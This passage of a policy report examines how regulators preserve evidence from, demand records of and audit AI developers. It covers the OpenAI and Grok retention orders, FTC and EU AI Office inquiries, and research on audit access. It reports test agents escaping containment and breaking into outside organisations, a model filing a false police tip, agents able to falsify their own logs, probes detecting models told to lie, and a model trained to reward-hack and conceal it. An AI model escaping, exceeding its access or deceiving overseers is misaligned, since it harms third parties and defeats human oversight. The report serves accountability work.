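Evidence from the end of the list often explains the most, but it is the hardest for outsiders to get. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call this the "volatility reachability inversion". Customers or the business that deployed the system are often the first to notice a harm, while the developer holds the weights and training data that might show its cause. The short-lived evidence may have passed through the deploying business's own servers, but it survives only if somebody arranged beforehand to record it. The law therefore has to require short-lived evidence to be recorded and compel the developer to hand over the later items on the list.

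Their invented case, in which a financial firm's agent steers clients to a fraudulent product, shows how this affects what each party can conclude. The cause may be poisoned examples in fine-tuning (further training that adapts a model to a task), a corrupt document in the retrieval store, or hidden instructions in a prompt. The provider may also have updated the model, or the policy checks that guard the agent's transaction tool may be weak.

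The deploying firm can collect customer histories and records of the policy checks, as well as the logs, prompts and retrieval store. It can rule out the corrupt document as the sole cause. The records also show that the checks ran as configured, though the configuration itself may have been bad. Dehghantanha and Homayoun give the firm's conclusion medium confidence.

The provider, which also holds the weights, fine-tuning data and training settings, blames poisoned training examples. It identifies them through training-data attribution, a family of methods that estimate which training examples contributed to an output. This conclusion is given high confidence, but Dehghantanha and Homayoun themselves warn that such methods are often approximate in large models and hard for others to reproduce. The provider here finds fault with its own model, but if it had blamed the firm's documents instead,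 nobody outside the company could have checked.

The regulator can save only transcripts, the version name that the provider reports and whatever the firm gives it. Because the original model has already been replaced, the regulator can build a surrogate, a model that imitates the original, to show that the harmful behaviour was systematic. A surrogate can't reveal what caused the behaviour, so the regulator has low confidence in its conclusion.

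Dehghantanha and Homayoun call their framework a first scaffold, and nobody has yet tested it across many real investigations. The order of volatility still seems a sensible guide to which evidence to secure first. We do not know how often access to the weights would settle a case when the logs were not enough.

### Why a saved copy may not reproduce the behaviour

A regulator that obtains a model's weights must still show that they belong to the model that caused the harm. Investigators can prove that a file has not changed since they copied it by comparing hashes, short strings calculated from the file's contents. Altering even one weight will almost certainly change the hash. But a hash cannot show that the provider was using that file to answer customers on a particular day. Nor can a product name, because the provider can change the model without changing the name.

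Dehghantanha and Homayoun call for "model version attestation", a verifiable, timestamped link between an observed behaviour and the exact model version, configuration, retrieved data and serving conditions that produced it. A provider could, for example, attach a digitally signed record to each response, with hashes of the weights, the system prompt and the retrieval store. It would have to sign the record when the response is generated, because a record written after a complaint would rest on the provider's word alone. Even a record signed at the time depends on the provider's software having reported the right version. The EU AI Act's logging rules point towards something like this, but the Act does not define it.

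An exact copy of the right model can still behave differently when an investigator replays the incident. The output depends on the temperature and the random seed, the number that starts the sequence of random choices. It may also depend on how the software prepared the input, which documents it retrieved, what outside tools returned, and which of several models the provider routed the request to.

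A single replay proves little. Suppose the agent recommends the fraudulent product in 2% of conversations like the client's. One replay would miss the behaviour 98% of the time, and the investigator would need about 149 independent replays for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once (1 − 0.98¹⁴⁹ ≈ 0.95). If somebody has since removed a document that helped to trigger the behaviour, it may not appear even in 149 replays. So a company can't clear itself with one clean replay, and the investigator still needs the original log to establish what happened to this client.

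### The order against OpenAI

The best-documented order to preserve AI logs came from a copyright lawsuit between private parties. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 and wanted ChatGPT's logs to find out how often the chatbot had repeated Times articles to users. In January 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang declined to order wholesale preservation, but asked whether OpenAI could separate or anonymise the chats that users had asked it to delete. On 13 May, still without a clear answer, Wang ordered the company to keep and separate all the output logs it would otherwise delete, until further notice (*In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, Wang, 2025). The order applied even if a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law might require it.

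The next day OpenAI (2025) asked the judge to reconsider. It already kept tens of billions of conversations, far more than any expert could review, and argued that nobody had shown the deleted ones would add anything. The order would also stop it from deleting a conversation at a user's request, such as one about a relative's health or immigration status. Complying required engineering work, infrastructure changes and computing resources. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Case Amplifies Legal Tension Between Discovery, Privacy* quotes the company's estimate of "months of engineering time", for a service with 300 million weekly users.

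Wang refused on 16 May, mainly because deletions could make the surviving chats unrepresentative. Both sides would have to study a sample of the chats, and somebody who had used ChatGPT to get round the newspaper's paywall might hear about the lawsuit and delete the chats that showed it. Suppose 1% of all chats reproduce an article, and users delete half of those chats but only a tenth of the others. Only about 0.56% of the surviving chats would then reproduce an article, so even a random sample of them would understate the copying by almost half.

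Wang did not decide whether the burden on OpenAI was proportionate. On 26 June District Judge Sidney Stein also refused to overturn the order. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that Stein thought it fair to infer that some users would delete chats because they had used the model to infringe copyright.

The order was slightly narrower in practice than its wording. According to OpenAI, it covered users of ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team and most API customers, but not users of ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu. It had no effect on API customers with "zero data retention" agreements, because OpenAI never logs their inputs or outputs. The company stored the saved chats separately, where only a small legal and security team could open them.

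OpenAI's general duty to save new logs ended on 26 September 2025, after 136 days, on terms that the two sides negotiated and the court approved in October. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) released OpenAI from keeping the saved logs of most requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. OpenAI had to keep the other saved logs and continue saving new ones from accounts linked to about 90 web domains that the newspapers had listed. Maatman, Donoho and Ryan, in *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*, advise companies to build systems that can pause deletion by user, region or product. If OpenAI had been able to do that in May, the court might have started with a narrower order.

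The two sides disagree about whether OpenAI obeyed. In a July 2026 motion for sanctions, the News Plaintiffs (2026) allege that it kept deleting logs after the order. They say that more than a million of the 20 million conversations chosen for an agreed sample had to be replaced because of these deletions, and another 731,402 because of a processing error. They also accuse OpenAI of making tens of billions of logs unsearchable by compressing them. OpenAI first produced the sample with over 19 billion redactions made by an AI tool, and Wang called the data "unusable".

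The motion presents only the newspapers' side. OpenAI told the court in 2025 that it deleted conversations only under its long-standing data practices. In March 2026 Wang put off deciding an earlier request for sanctions but ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). Those logs dated from before OpenAI installed a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected text, so they could show behaviour that a test of the current system would miss. The court does not appear to have ruled on the July motion yet.

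### The order to keep records on Grok

A regulator can sometimes act much sooner, because nobody has to sue first. Around the start of 2026, users of X were asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs, including children. GDN Online's *EU Commission has ordered X to retain all Grok documents* reported that on 8 January the European Commission announced that X had to keep all its internal documents and data on Grok until the end of the year. The Commission did so by extending a 2025 order about X's algorithms and the spread of illegal content. Its spokesperson said it had doubts about X's compliance and might need the documents later. Digital Watch's *EU instructs X to keep all Grok chatbot records* identifies the Digital Services Act as the legal basis.

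The Commission opened a formal investigation into Grok only on 26 January, to examine whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its service, according to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). By then, X had already been required to keep the evidence for more than two weeks.

Internal documents may matter more than logs in this case, because the Commission must find out what X assessed and what it did. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok. Vergnolle also cites internal documents suggesting that only two or three people worked on Grok's safety for most of 2025. Keeping records like these should cost X much less than saving every deleted chat cost OpenAI. But the word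 "data" could also cover Grok's logs and old checkpoints, and a company could dispute whether it does.

The case was still undecided on 3 December 2026, less than a month before the retention period in the January order runs out. If the Commission needs the records in 2027, it will have to extend the period again or rely on some other duty to keep them.

### What an order should name

A preservation order, like a demand for access, is safer if it lists the items it covers. For a trained model, it should name at least the following:

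| Item | What to ask the company to keep | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints | Every version in service during the period, with its hash and dates of use | The current model may behave differently |
| Prompts | Each system prompt, with the date and author of every change | A change of instructions can alter behaviour overnight |
| Settings | Temperature, random seeds, filters and tool permissions | A replay needs the original conditions |
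| Routing | Which model and version handled each request | One product name may cover several models |
| Logs | Inputs, outputs and tool calls, including those that users delete, in searchable form | The surviving logs may be a biased sample |
| Retrieval data | A dated copy of the documents and of the agent's memory | Either can change without any change to the model |
| Evaluation results | Tests before and after release, with the raw outputs | A summary may leave out failures |
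| Staff messages | Discussions of the release, the incident and any deletion | They show what people knew and decided |

Checkpoints are much easier to preserve than logs. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, so ten checkpoints would fit on a few ordinary hard disks. The logs of a popular chatbot are a much bigger burden, and they contain the private conversations of people who are not suspected of anything. It therefore makes sense for the order to cover checkpoints broadly, limit logs by product, period, region or type of user, and set a date for its own review. The order may need to cover more of the logs at first, until the investigator knows which ones matter.

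A preservation order also has to bind everyone who holds part of the evidence. If the regulator in the financial-advice case served the order only on the firm, the provider could still lawfully discard the old weights and fine-tuning data. A company under such an order can keep the material sealed while lawyers argue about access, because the order only requires it to save the evidence.

### Standing duties to keep logs

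A preservation order can't recover logs that a company has already deleted or never created. The EU AI Act partly fills this gap with duties that apply before anybody suspects a problem. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Dehghantanha and Homayoun interpret this as requiring records good enough to identify risky situations and reconstruct how the system worked. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. The AI Office can also order retention under Article 75a, alongside its powers over general-purpose models.

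These duties cover only some AI systems. The Act classifies systems as high-risk mainly by their use, such as recruitment or credit scoring, and its obligations take effect in stages. A general chatbot does not fall under Articles 12 and 19 merely because millions of people use it. Recommending investments does not appear to be on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the firm in the example might have had no duty under these articles to keep the logs on which its case depends.

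Even for a high-risk system, the logs may not be enough. The rules do not specify fields for an agent's tool calls or memory, and they do not require anyone to keep activations. Six months can also be too short a time to keep logs. Almost 17 months passed between the New York Times's complaint and the order against OpenAI, so a six-month retention period for logs from the week of the complaint would have ended almost a year before the order.

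The company under investigation usually writes and stores the logs itself, and an agent with access to them could falsify its own record. An operator can reduce that risk by immediately copying each entry to a separate system that the agent cannot alter, but neither article specifically requires this.

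## Demanding documents and testimony from an AI developer

Once the evidence is safe, the investigator has to ask for it. An AI developer holds a huge number of records and has its own names for most of them, so an outsider may not know what to request. A developer that wants to disclose little can legally exploit this.

### What to ask for

Evaluation results are easy to misread without the details of the test. Suppose a developer reports that its model helped with a forbidden task in 2% of attempts. If the attempts are independent, somebody who tries ten times will succeed at least once about 18% of the time (1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.18), and the developer could truthfully publish either figure. The investigator therefore needs the prompts, the raw outputs, the number of attempts, the scoring rule, the checkpoint tested and the active safeguards. The demand should also cover tests that the developer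 abandoned or reran, because otherwise the investigator may receive only the best result.

Incident records include automatic alerts, engineers' tickets, chat threads and any later review of what went wrong. An investigator should also ask for records of near misses and of events that staff considered too minor to report, because that judgement may be in dispute.

The useful documents for investigating a release decision are those that the people in charge had in front of them when they approved the model, and any objections. Every dated version of a risk assessment is worth having. If somebody lowered a risk rating between two drafts, the investigator will want to know who did it and why.

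Training-run records show what the developer trained, when, on which data, and which checkpoint became the product. The regulator can check these against compute accounts, which record how many chips worked on each job and for how long. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per weight for each token of text. A model with 200 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens would need 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second per chip, that is 12.5 million chip-hours. If the accounts show 20 million for the project, the company should explain the other 7.5 million, which may have gone to failed starts and small experiments, or to a training run that the company left off its list. The number of operations also matters legally, since the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations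 poses systemic risk, which brings extra duties.

A developer's correspondence with outside testers can show which version of the system they received, how long they had to test it, and whether the developer asked them to change their report. The testers have their own copies of this correspondence, so a regulator can demand both sets and compare them.

### A weak request and a strong one

Anthropic's invented police tip, which one of its models sent during an automated test in July 2026, makes a convenient example. An investigator in a hurry might write:

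> Provide all documents concerning the safety testing of your AI agents.

The company could reasonably object that the demand covers millions of files. It could also decide that "safety testing" means the work of one team and leave out the test that produced the tip, since another team ran it to measure ability. Or it could send everything, leaving the investigator to spend months looking for the relevant hundred pages. The investigator would struggle to prove that any of these answers was incomplete, because nobody could say what a complete one would contain.

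A stronger request might read:

> For each automated test between 1 June and 9 October 2026 in which a Claude model could reach the live internet, provide: (1) the test's name, purpose, dates and responsible manager, and the exact model version and settings; (2) the instructions given to the model, with the date and author of every change; (3) a list of every run in which the model submitted a form, logged in or changed anything on an outside website, with the full log of each; (4) the scoring rule, and the score each of those runs received; (5) all staff messages about those runs, and a written statement of when each manager first learned of them; and (6) the name of whoever decided whether to tell the website's owner or a public authority, and the records that person used. If a record no longer exists, state who deleted it, when and why. If the company uses other names for any of these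 items, list those names.

This request describes events rather than using the company's labels, so it applies no matter which team ran the test. An investigator can also check the answers against each other. If the list contains 40 runs but the logs show form submissions in 55, the company has to explain the other 15. Part of the request calls for new written answers, which a US civil investigative demand can require.

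An investigator must already know a good deal to write a precise demand, so it makes sense to ask first for a short inventory of tests, record systems and teams, and then draft the detailed demand from it. A very precise demand can also miss whatever the investigator did not imagine, so it should end with an open question about any other incident of the same kind.

### The Federal Trade Commission's demands

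The FTC began its inquiry into AI companies in the summer of 2026, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The inquiry became public on 30 September amid scrutiny of previously undisclosed security incidents, Walker (2026) reported in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*. On 14 October, the agency sent civil investigative demands to Anthropic and OpenAI.

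Each of the FTC's demands runs to more than 50 pages, according to a source quoted in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). The agency wants documents about security incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, as well as marketing materials. It also plans to send demands to other AI organisations.

Marketing materials are relevant to the FTC's inquiry into safety incidents because the FTC has no AI safety statute to enforce and is relying on its general authority over unfair or deceptive practices. A practice is deceptive if a claim or omission is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions, and the FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead. Investigators can therefore compare an advertisement with internal test results from the same month, which requires no access to the model.

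A developer that never told consumers how it contains its test models may not have deceived them if one escapes. The FTC could argue instead that poor containment is unfair, which requires a substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that other benefits do not outweigh. In 2015 a federal appeals court accepted that the agency could use this rule against the hotel group Wyndham for weak computer security. In that case, though, hackers had stolen data belonging to the hotels' own customers. An organisation that a test agent breaks into may not be the developer's customer, and the organisation's users may never have heard of the developer.

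On 26 October the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. A spokesperson told Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, that individuals at other AI companies had received such demands too, but did not name them. This leaves it unclear whether the agency is singling Anthropic out. The company had warned in its share-offering filing that it would probably continue to face disproportionate government scrutiny, and said the inquiry could bring significant costs and force it to change its models' design. OpenAI promised to "engage constructively", according to Stanciuc (2026), in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*. The FTC does not appear to have announced any findings by early December.

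### The AI Office's requests

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It first used them on 24 August, when it sent letters titled "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the letters went to some developers of the most advanced models. Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner for technology, said the Commission had left out others because it was already in close contact with them.

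Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how developers prevent people, or an AI, from stealing a model. It also asked how much access developers give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety advice, and how they monitor use after release. A company that ignores such a letter does not immediately face a fine, but the Commission can send a further request and fine the company if it doesn't answer that one.

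It emerged in October that the inquiry concerned incidents during tests that summer. An OpenAI agent had broken into the model-hosting platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating both companies. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying that report, says the companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests.

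The Commission's questions suggest what the voluntary accounts left out. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the Commission wanted more detail on the breaches and asked whether they had affected any organisations based in the EU. Virkkunen's list of topics in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) includes whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. A company writing a voluntary account for the public has little reason to work out which victims were European, yet the AI Office's authority may depend on that.

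According to the newest reports, from 4 to 6 December, the Commission is preparing formal investigations of both companies. Stanciuc writes that these could open this month or slip to January. The Commission's spokesperson said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Opening proceedings would not mean that either company had broken the law. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* sets out the governing regulation, which has applied since 10 August. Under this regulation, the company can see the file and answer preliminary findings in writing before any fine, which could reach 3% of annual turnover.

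### Whether the AI Act covers internal testing

The companies may have a good defence. Article 2(8) of the Act excludes research, testing and development of a model or system before the developer places it on the market or puts it into service. Both incidents happened during tests. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to such activity and that its drafters never foresaw agents escaping from tests. He thought it a stretch to say that a company puts an agent into service when the agent escapes.

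An anonymous Commission official accepted that the AI Office would not enforce the AI Act during testing. But the official said that "the AI Act becomes enforceable" if a model escapes and affects the EU market, and that this had happened with Hugging Face. Euronews reported that the Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

The comparison doesn't quite answer the legal objection, though it is appealing as policy. The test in Article 2(8) is whether the developer has released the model, not whether the model has done harm. The Act defines placing on the market in terms of supplying something for distribution or use in the course of business, and a break-in is not a supply in any ordinary sense. Scannell's reading seems better for a model that the developer has used only in experiments.

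The Commission has other arguments, though. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Act obliges OpenAI and Anthropic to assess and reduce the systemic risks of the powerful models they have on the market. If one of those models was involved in an incident, or had the same weaknesses as the model that was, the exemption would be a much weaker defence.

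The Act may also cover some unreleased models. In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) warns companies not to assume that such models are always exempt, and points out that, according to OpenAI's own report, an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face break-in. A recital to the Act excludes models used for purely internal processes, but only if those processes are not essential to a product for others and do not affect people's rights. A model that writes much of the code for a public chatbot might not qualify for this exclusion.

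Article 2(8) also does not exempt testing in real-world conditions. The exemption may therefore not cover the police tip, since Anthropic deliberately gave the model live web pages, whereas OpenAI's agent got out of an environment meant to contain it. Even this argument is uncertain, because the Act's definition of real-world testing seems to be written for planned trials of a product.

To settle any of these points, the AI Office needs to learn from the companies which models took part, whether customers could use them, what work they did inside the company and whom they affected. It would be odd if a company could withhold these facts by relying on an exemption that depends on them. The AI Office can reduce the risk of a challenge by tying each question to a released model or to the facts that decide whether the exemption applies.

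### What a regulator hears of at all

An investigator can't draft a demand about an incident that nobody has disclosed. Reporting laws determine which incidents a company must disclose, and most start with a definition of harm. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that only China and the EU had adopted reporting mandates for general-purpose AI by July 2025. California adopted one that September in the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53).

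SB 53 requires developers of the largest models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. As enacted, the law recognises four kinds of incident:

- somebody gets unauthorised access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
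- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

The definition is narrow. If a thief copied the weights of a leading model, the developer would have to report it under the first item only if somebody was hurt. "Catastrophic" means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The false tip to the Philadelphia police would not qualify even if the model were large enough for the law to apply, because it injured nobody and deceived the police rather than Anthropic. A break-in during an internal cybersecurity test would probably be reportable only if it fit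 the fourth item, and the company's lawyers could dispute almost every phrase of that item.

SB 53 also requires large developers to send state officials regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. These summaries may alert officials to a danger before it causes an incident, but the developers write them.

The EU's definition is somewhat broader. The Act's list of serious incidents covers death, serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights obligations, and serious harm to property or the environment (DLA Piper, 2025). DLA Piper notes that many of these terms are vague or undefined. Providers of models with systemic risk must report such incidents "without undue delay", and the Commission has said that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's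 *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face incident. Herbosch and Bastians (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Act required a report in that case but may not in future ones. A definition of reportable incidents based on harm that has already occurred will usually exclude cases where an agent gets into another company's network but happens to do little harm. Such a case may be a better warning than one that caused harm, because the same agent could do more next time.

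The US government has taken a broader approach since the police tip became public. Curi reports that the government's Super Intelligence Force, which the FTC's chair co-leads, announced an industry-wide mandate to report and fix incidents immediately. If this includes near misses, officials could receive far more reports than California will, but they would need staff to sort the serious ones from the trivial. Bot Mutiny reports that the EU's Scientific Panel, an expert group that advises the AI Office, told Virkkunen in October that many incidents may still go unreported.

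### Engineers and whistleblowers

The FTC can question witnesses under oath. The AI Office makes its requests under Article 91 of the AI Act, which covers documents and information but does not mention oral testimony. An EU investigator may therefore have to rely on written answers that lawyers have edited, or on engineers who agree to talk.

Executives can explain who approved a release, what they knew and how they divided money between safety and other work, but they may know very little about a particular test. The engineer who ran it can say whether an alert went to a channel nobody read, or whether the team restarted the test after a bad result. It's usually best for the regulator to read the logs and messages first and then interview these people separately, so that each has to explain specific records instead of agreeing on a general story.

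The interviewer should record what an engineer saw separately from what the engineer infers. "I saw the model submit the form at 14:10" is evidence of an event, while "It submitted the form because it misunderstood the instructions" is a hypothesis about a trained model, and the person who built the model may be wrong. Recording the hypothesis allows another engineer to test it later.

Staff may also come forward before the regulator demands anything. If an employee reports that a team reran a failed test three times before a launch, the investigator knows exactly which records to name. Employees take a considerable risk by coming forward, and companies have sometimes increased it. Until 2024, OpenAI had departing staff sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. It dropped the practice after the news site Vox reported on it.

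SB 53 forbids developers of the largest models to punish certain employees for warning the state's attorney general, a federal authority or their own managers. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the law or poses a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such warnings. But these protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An accountant who notices an unexplained training run, or a contractor who labels data, would have to rely on more general laws.

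The EU's Whistleblower Directive covers a wider group, including contractors and job applicants, and has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. The AI Office also runs a channel for anonymous reports. The directive protects people who reasonably believed that their report was true and within its scope, so an honest mistake about the research exemption should not by itself remove the protection. The directive would probably give little protection to an engineer whose American employer fires them in San Francisco.

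### What papers and witnesses can prove

Documents are the best evidence of what a company knew. If a manager replied to an alert on 20 July, the company cannot credibly claim that it first learned of the incident in September. Documents can also show that a company did not follow a required process. If the law requires a risk assessment before release and the company can produce only one written afterwards, that is evidence of a violation even if the model is harmless.

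False statements are often the easiest breach to prove, because the investigator needs only the statement and the records that contradict it, and does not have to establish why a model did anything. SB 53 prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, but excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

Documents and testimony cannot establish how a model behaves in general. Suppose a company hands over complete and honest records of 300 independent test runs with no failures. A model with a true failure rate of 1% would still produce that record about 5% of the time, and it would fail about 10,000 times a day if customers started a million similar runs daily. The records also cover only the prompts that the company's staff thought to try, on the version they had at the time.

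## Which questions need access to the model's internals

Whether officials need access to a model's weights and activations depends on what they have to prove. The easiest way to test a model is to send it questions and read the answers, as any customer can. Officials can learn more from the weights and activations, but few people know how to interpret them.

### Three audits with different amounts of access

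*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) tests whether an auditor can make up for limited access with more queries or more computing capacity. The auditor in the experiments was a probe, a small neural network trained on examples with known answers.

At the lowest level of access, the probe received only the model's final output. Goyal and colleagues then added the numerical score or probabilities behind that output, followed by the activations of the hidden layers, which are the stages of calculation between input and output. They added these layers one at a time, starting with the one nearest the output. They also varied the number of queries and the probe's computing capacity, which they measured by its number of weights. For each combination, they trained a probe 64 times, with different random choices each time. If two combinations give equally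 good results, an auditor can trade one resource for another.

One task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups:

Δ = |average prediction for group 1 − average prediction for group 0|

If a model approves 60% of applicants from one group and 50% from the other, the gap is 0.10. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers with gaps of different sizes on invented data, and measured the probe's mean absolute error, the average distance between its estimate and the true gap. If the probe estimates 0.13 for a gap of 0.10, its error is 0.03.

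Access to internals reduced the error by only 0.01 to 0.03. A larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. Raising the number of queries from 4 to 100 reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10, provided the probe had at least 10,000 weights.

This makes sense because a fairness gap depends only on the model's outputs, so an investigator could also estimate it without a probe, by counting approvals. With 50 test applicants in each group, the standard error for the example above would be √(0.6 × 0.4/50 + 0.5 × 0.5/50) ≈ 0.10, as large as the gap itself. With 5,000 in each group, it would be about 0.01. So a company that limits a regulator to a few dozen queries may obstruct a discrimination inquiry more than one that withholds its weights.

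Goyal and colleagues got very different results when they tested for swapped answers, where a developer responds to an auditor's query with the model's answer to a different input, perhaps to make a biased model look fair. They used 1,500 small classifiers and chose each substitute input to resemble the real one but produce the opposite prediction with similar confidence.

They measured success with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen swapped answer a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

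When the probe had only the model's bare prediction, its AUROC stayed at about 0.50, no better than chance, however many queries or weights it had, because a "yes" looks the same whichever input produced it. On average, the numerical score added 0.08, the last hidden layer 0.06 and the first hidden layer 0.05, while the middle layer added almost nothing. The resulting average was only about 0.69, although it includes probes with very few queries. More queries helped up to about 100 per model.

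An investigator who suspects a company of swapping answers can't find out whether this is happening by asking the same interface more questions. The model's activations help partly because they are harder to fake than a single "yes", but a company that supplies them could in principle fake them too. It would be safer for officials to watch the test run on a verified copy of the model, if the law allows it.

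### Detecting lies

In the last of the three tasks, Goyal and colleagues used recorded conversations with four real language models. The models had 24 to 72 billion weights each and were open-weight, meaning anyone can download them. A system prompt instructed each model either to be truthful or to deceive the user about whether a statement was true. A reply counted as a lie if the model had instructions to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise got right. The probe had access to the question and the reply but not the system prompt.

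| What the probe could use | AUROC with 100 transcripts | AUROC with 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | About 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

Seeing one hidden layer thus helped slightly more than having thirty times as many transcripts. Further layers added 0.01 or less each on average, and making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035. An auditor who can see the layer nearest the output may gain little from demanding the rest.

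The results varied a good deal by model, though. Probes using only the reply text scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma but only 0.78 on a model from the French company Mistral. Extra transcripts could make up for missing hidden layers only on Mistral's model. A regulator that set a standard level of access after studying one model might ask for too much or too little on the next.

The probes did much worse on kinds of lies absent from their training data. With the most data and full access, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On one type, in which a model under pressure changes the answer it normally gives, the probes for two of the models scored about 0.49 and 0.47, no better than chance. More training examples usually made the results on new types slightly worse. Goyal and colleagues think the probes may have learned to recognise signs of an instruction to lie, which are missing when a model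 lies for some other reason.

This is a serious problem for an investigator, who will rarely have hundreds of confirmed lies of exactly the kind in dispute. When lies are rare, most of the replies a detector flags may also be honest. A detector with an AUROC of 0.92 might catch 84% of lies and wrongly flag 16% of honest replies. If 100 of 10,000 replies were lies, it would flag 84 of them along with 1,584 honest replies. Officials could use such a detector to decide which conversations to read first, but not to prove that any one reply was a lie.

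The experiments have other limits. Two of the three tasks used tiny classifiers with five inputs and invented data, and it is unknown how well those results apply to a commercial language model. The lie-detection task used a benchmark and models smaller than the leading commercial ones. The charts show the best of 64 runs on the test data, which makes the probes look better than they are, though a better method might outperform all of them. Goyal and colleagues also did not test access to training data, or an auditor who chooses each query after seeing the last answer. They still seem right in their main conclusion that a regulator should decide on access, queries and computing capacity together, and for a specific allegation.

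### Why outputs may not be enough

The debate used to focus more on access alone. In 2021, Google told the EU that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than direct access to its source code, such as auditing its inputs and outputs. In 2024, Casper and colleagues called this claim unsubstantiated and argued that black-box access was insufficient for a rigorous audit.

An auditor who can only query a model cannot try every possible input. They have to guess which ones matter, and may miss a jailbreak (a prompt that gets round the safeguards) or a backdoor (a hidden trigger that changes the model's behaviour). With access to the model's internals, known as white-box access, an auditor can calculate gradients, which show how a small change to the input would change the output, and use them to search for harmful inputs systematically. If an audit tests only outputs, a developer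 that knows the tests can also correct the model's answers to them without repairing the underlying fault.

Casper and colleagues gave the example of a model that might pander to users' politics. Black-box tests can only collect examples in which it doesn't. If an auditor examined the model's activations and found no trace of whether the user was conservative or liberal, that would be stronger evidence that the model treats both alike, though the auditor might have missed a trace that was there.

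This is consistent with the view in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that black-box access is the minimum, since a minimum need not be sufficient. Auditors can use black-box access on models of any design and can test situations that the system has not yet encountered in use. Casper and colleagues themselves noted that researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on closed models on an open model, then tried them on the closed one. An investigator can therefore get some of the benefit of white-box methods without the company's weights.

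Later work has moved towards matching access to the purpose of an audit. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance, each requiring deeper access than the last. Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level, and neither of the top two levels is feasible yet. So even a regulator with very good access may have to rely on penalties for false answers.

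### Searching for a hidden objective

A model is harder to investigate when nobody outside the company can say what is wrong with it. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) divides the methods for finding a hidden objective into searching the training data, questioning the model, and examining its weights or activations.

Samuel Marks and colleagues compared teams with different access to a language model in a 2025 "auditing game". They trained the model to pursue reward hacking, which means seeking a high score in training instead of doing the task well. *Diff Mining* (2026) reports that they gave it 52 false beliefs about reward models, the software that scores a model's answers during training. One was that reward models favour recipes containing chocolate. They then trained the model to hide all this.

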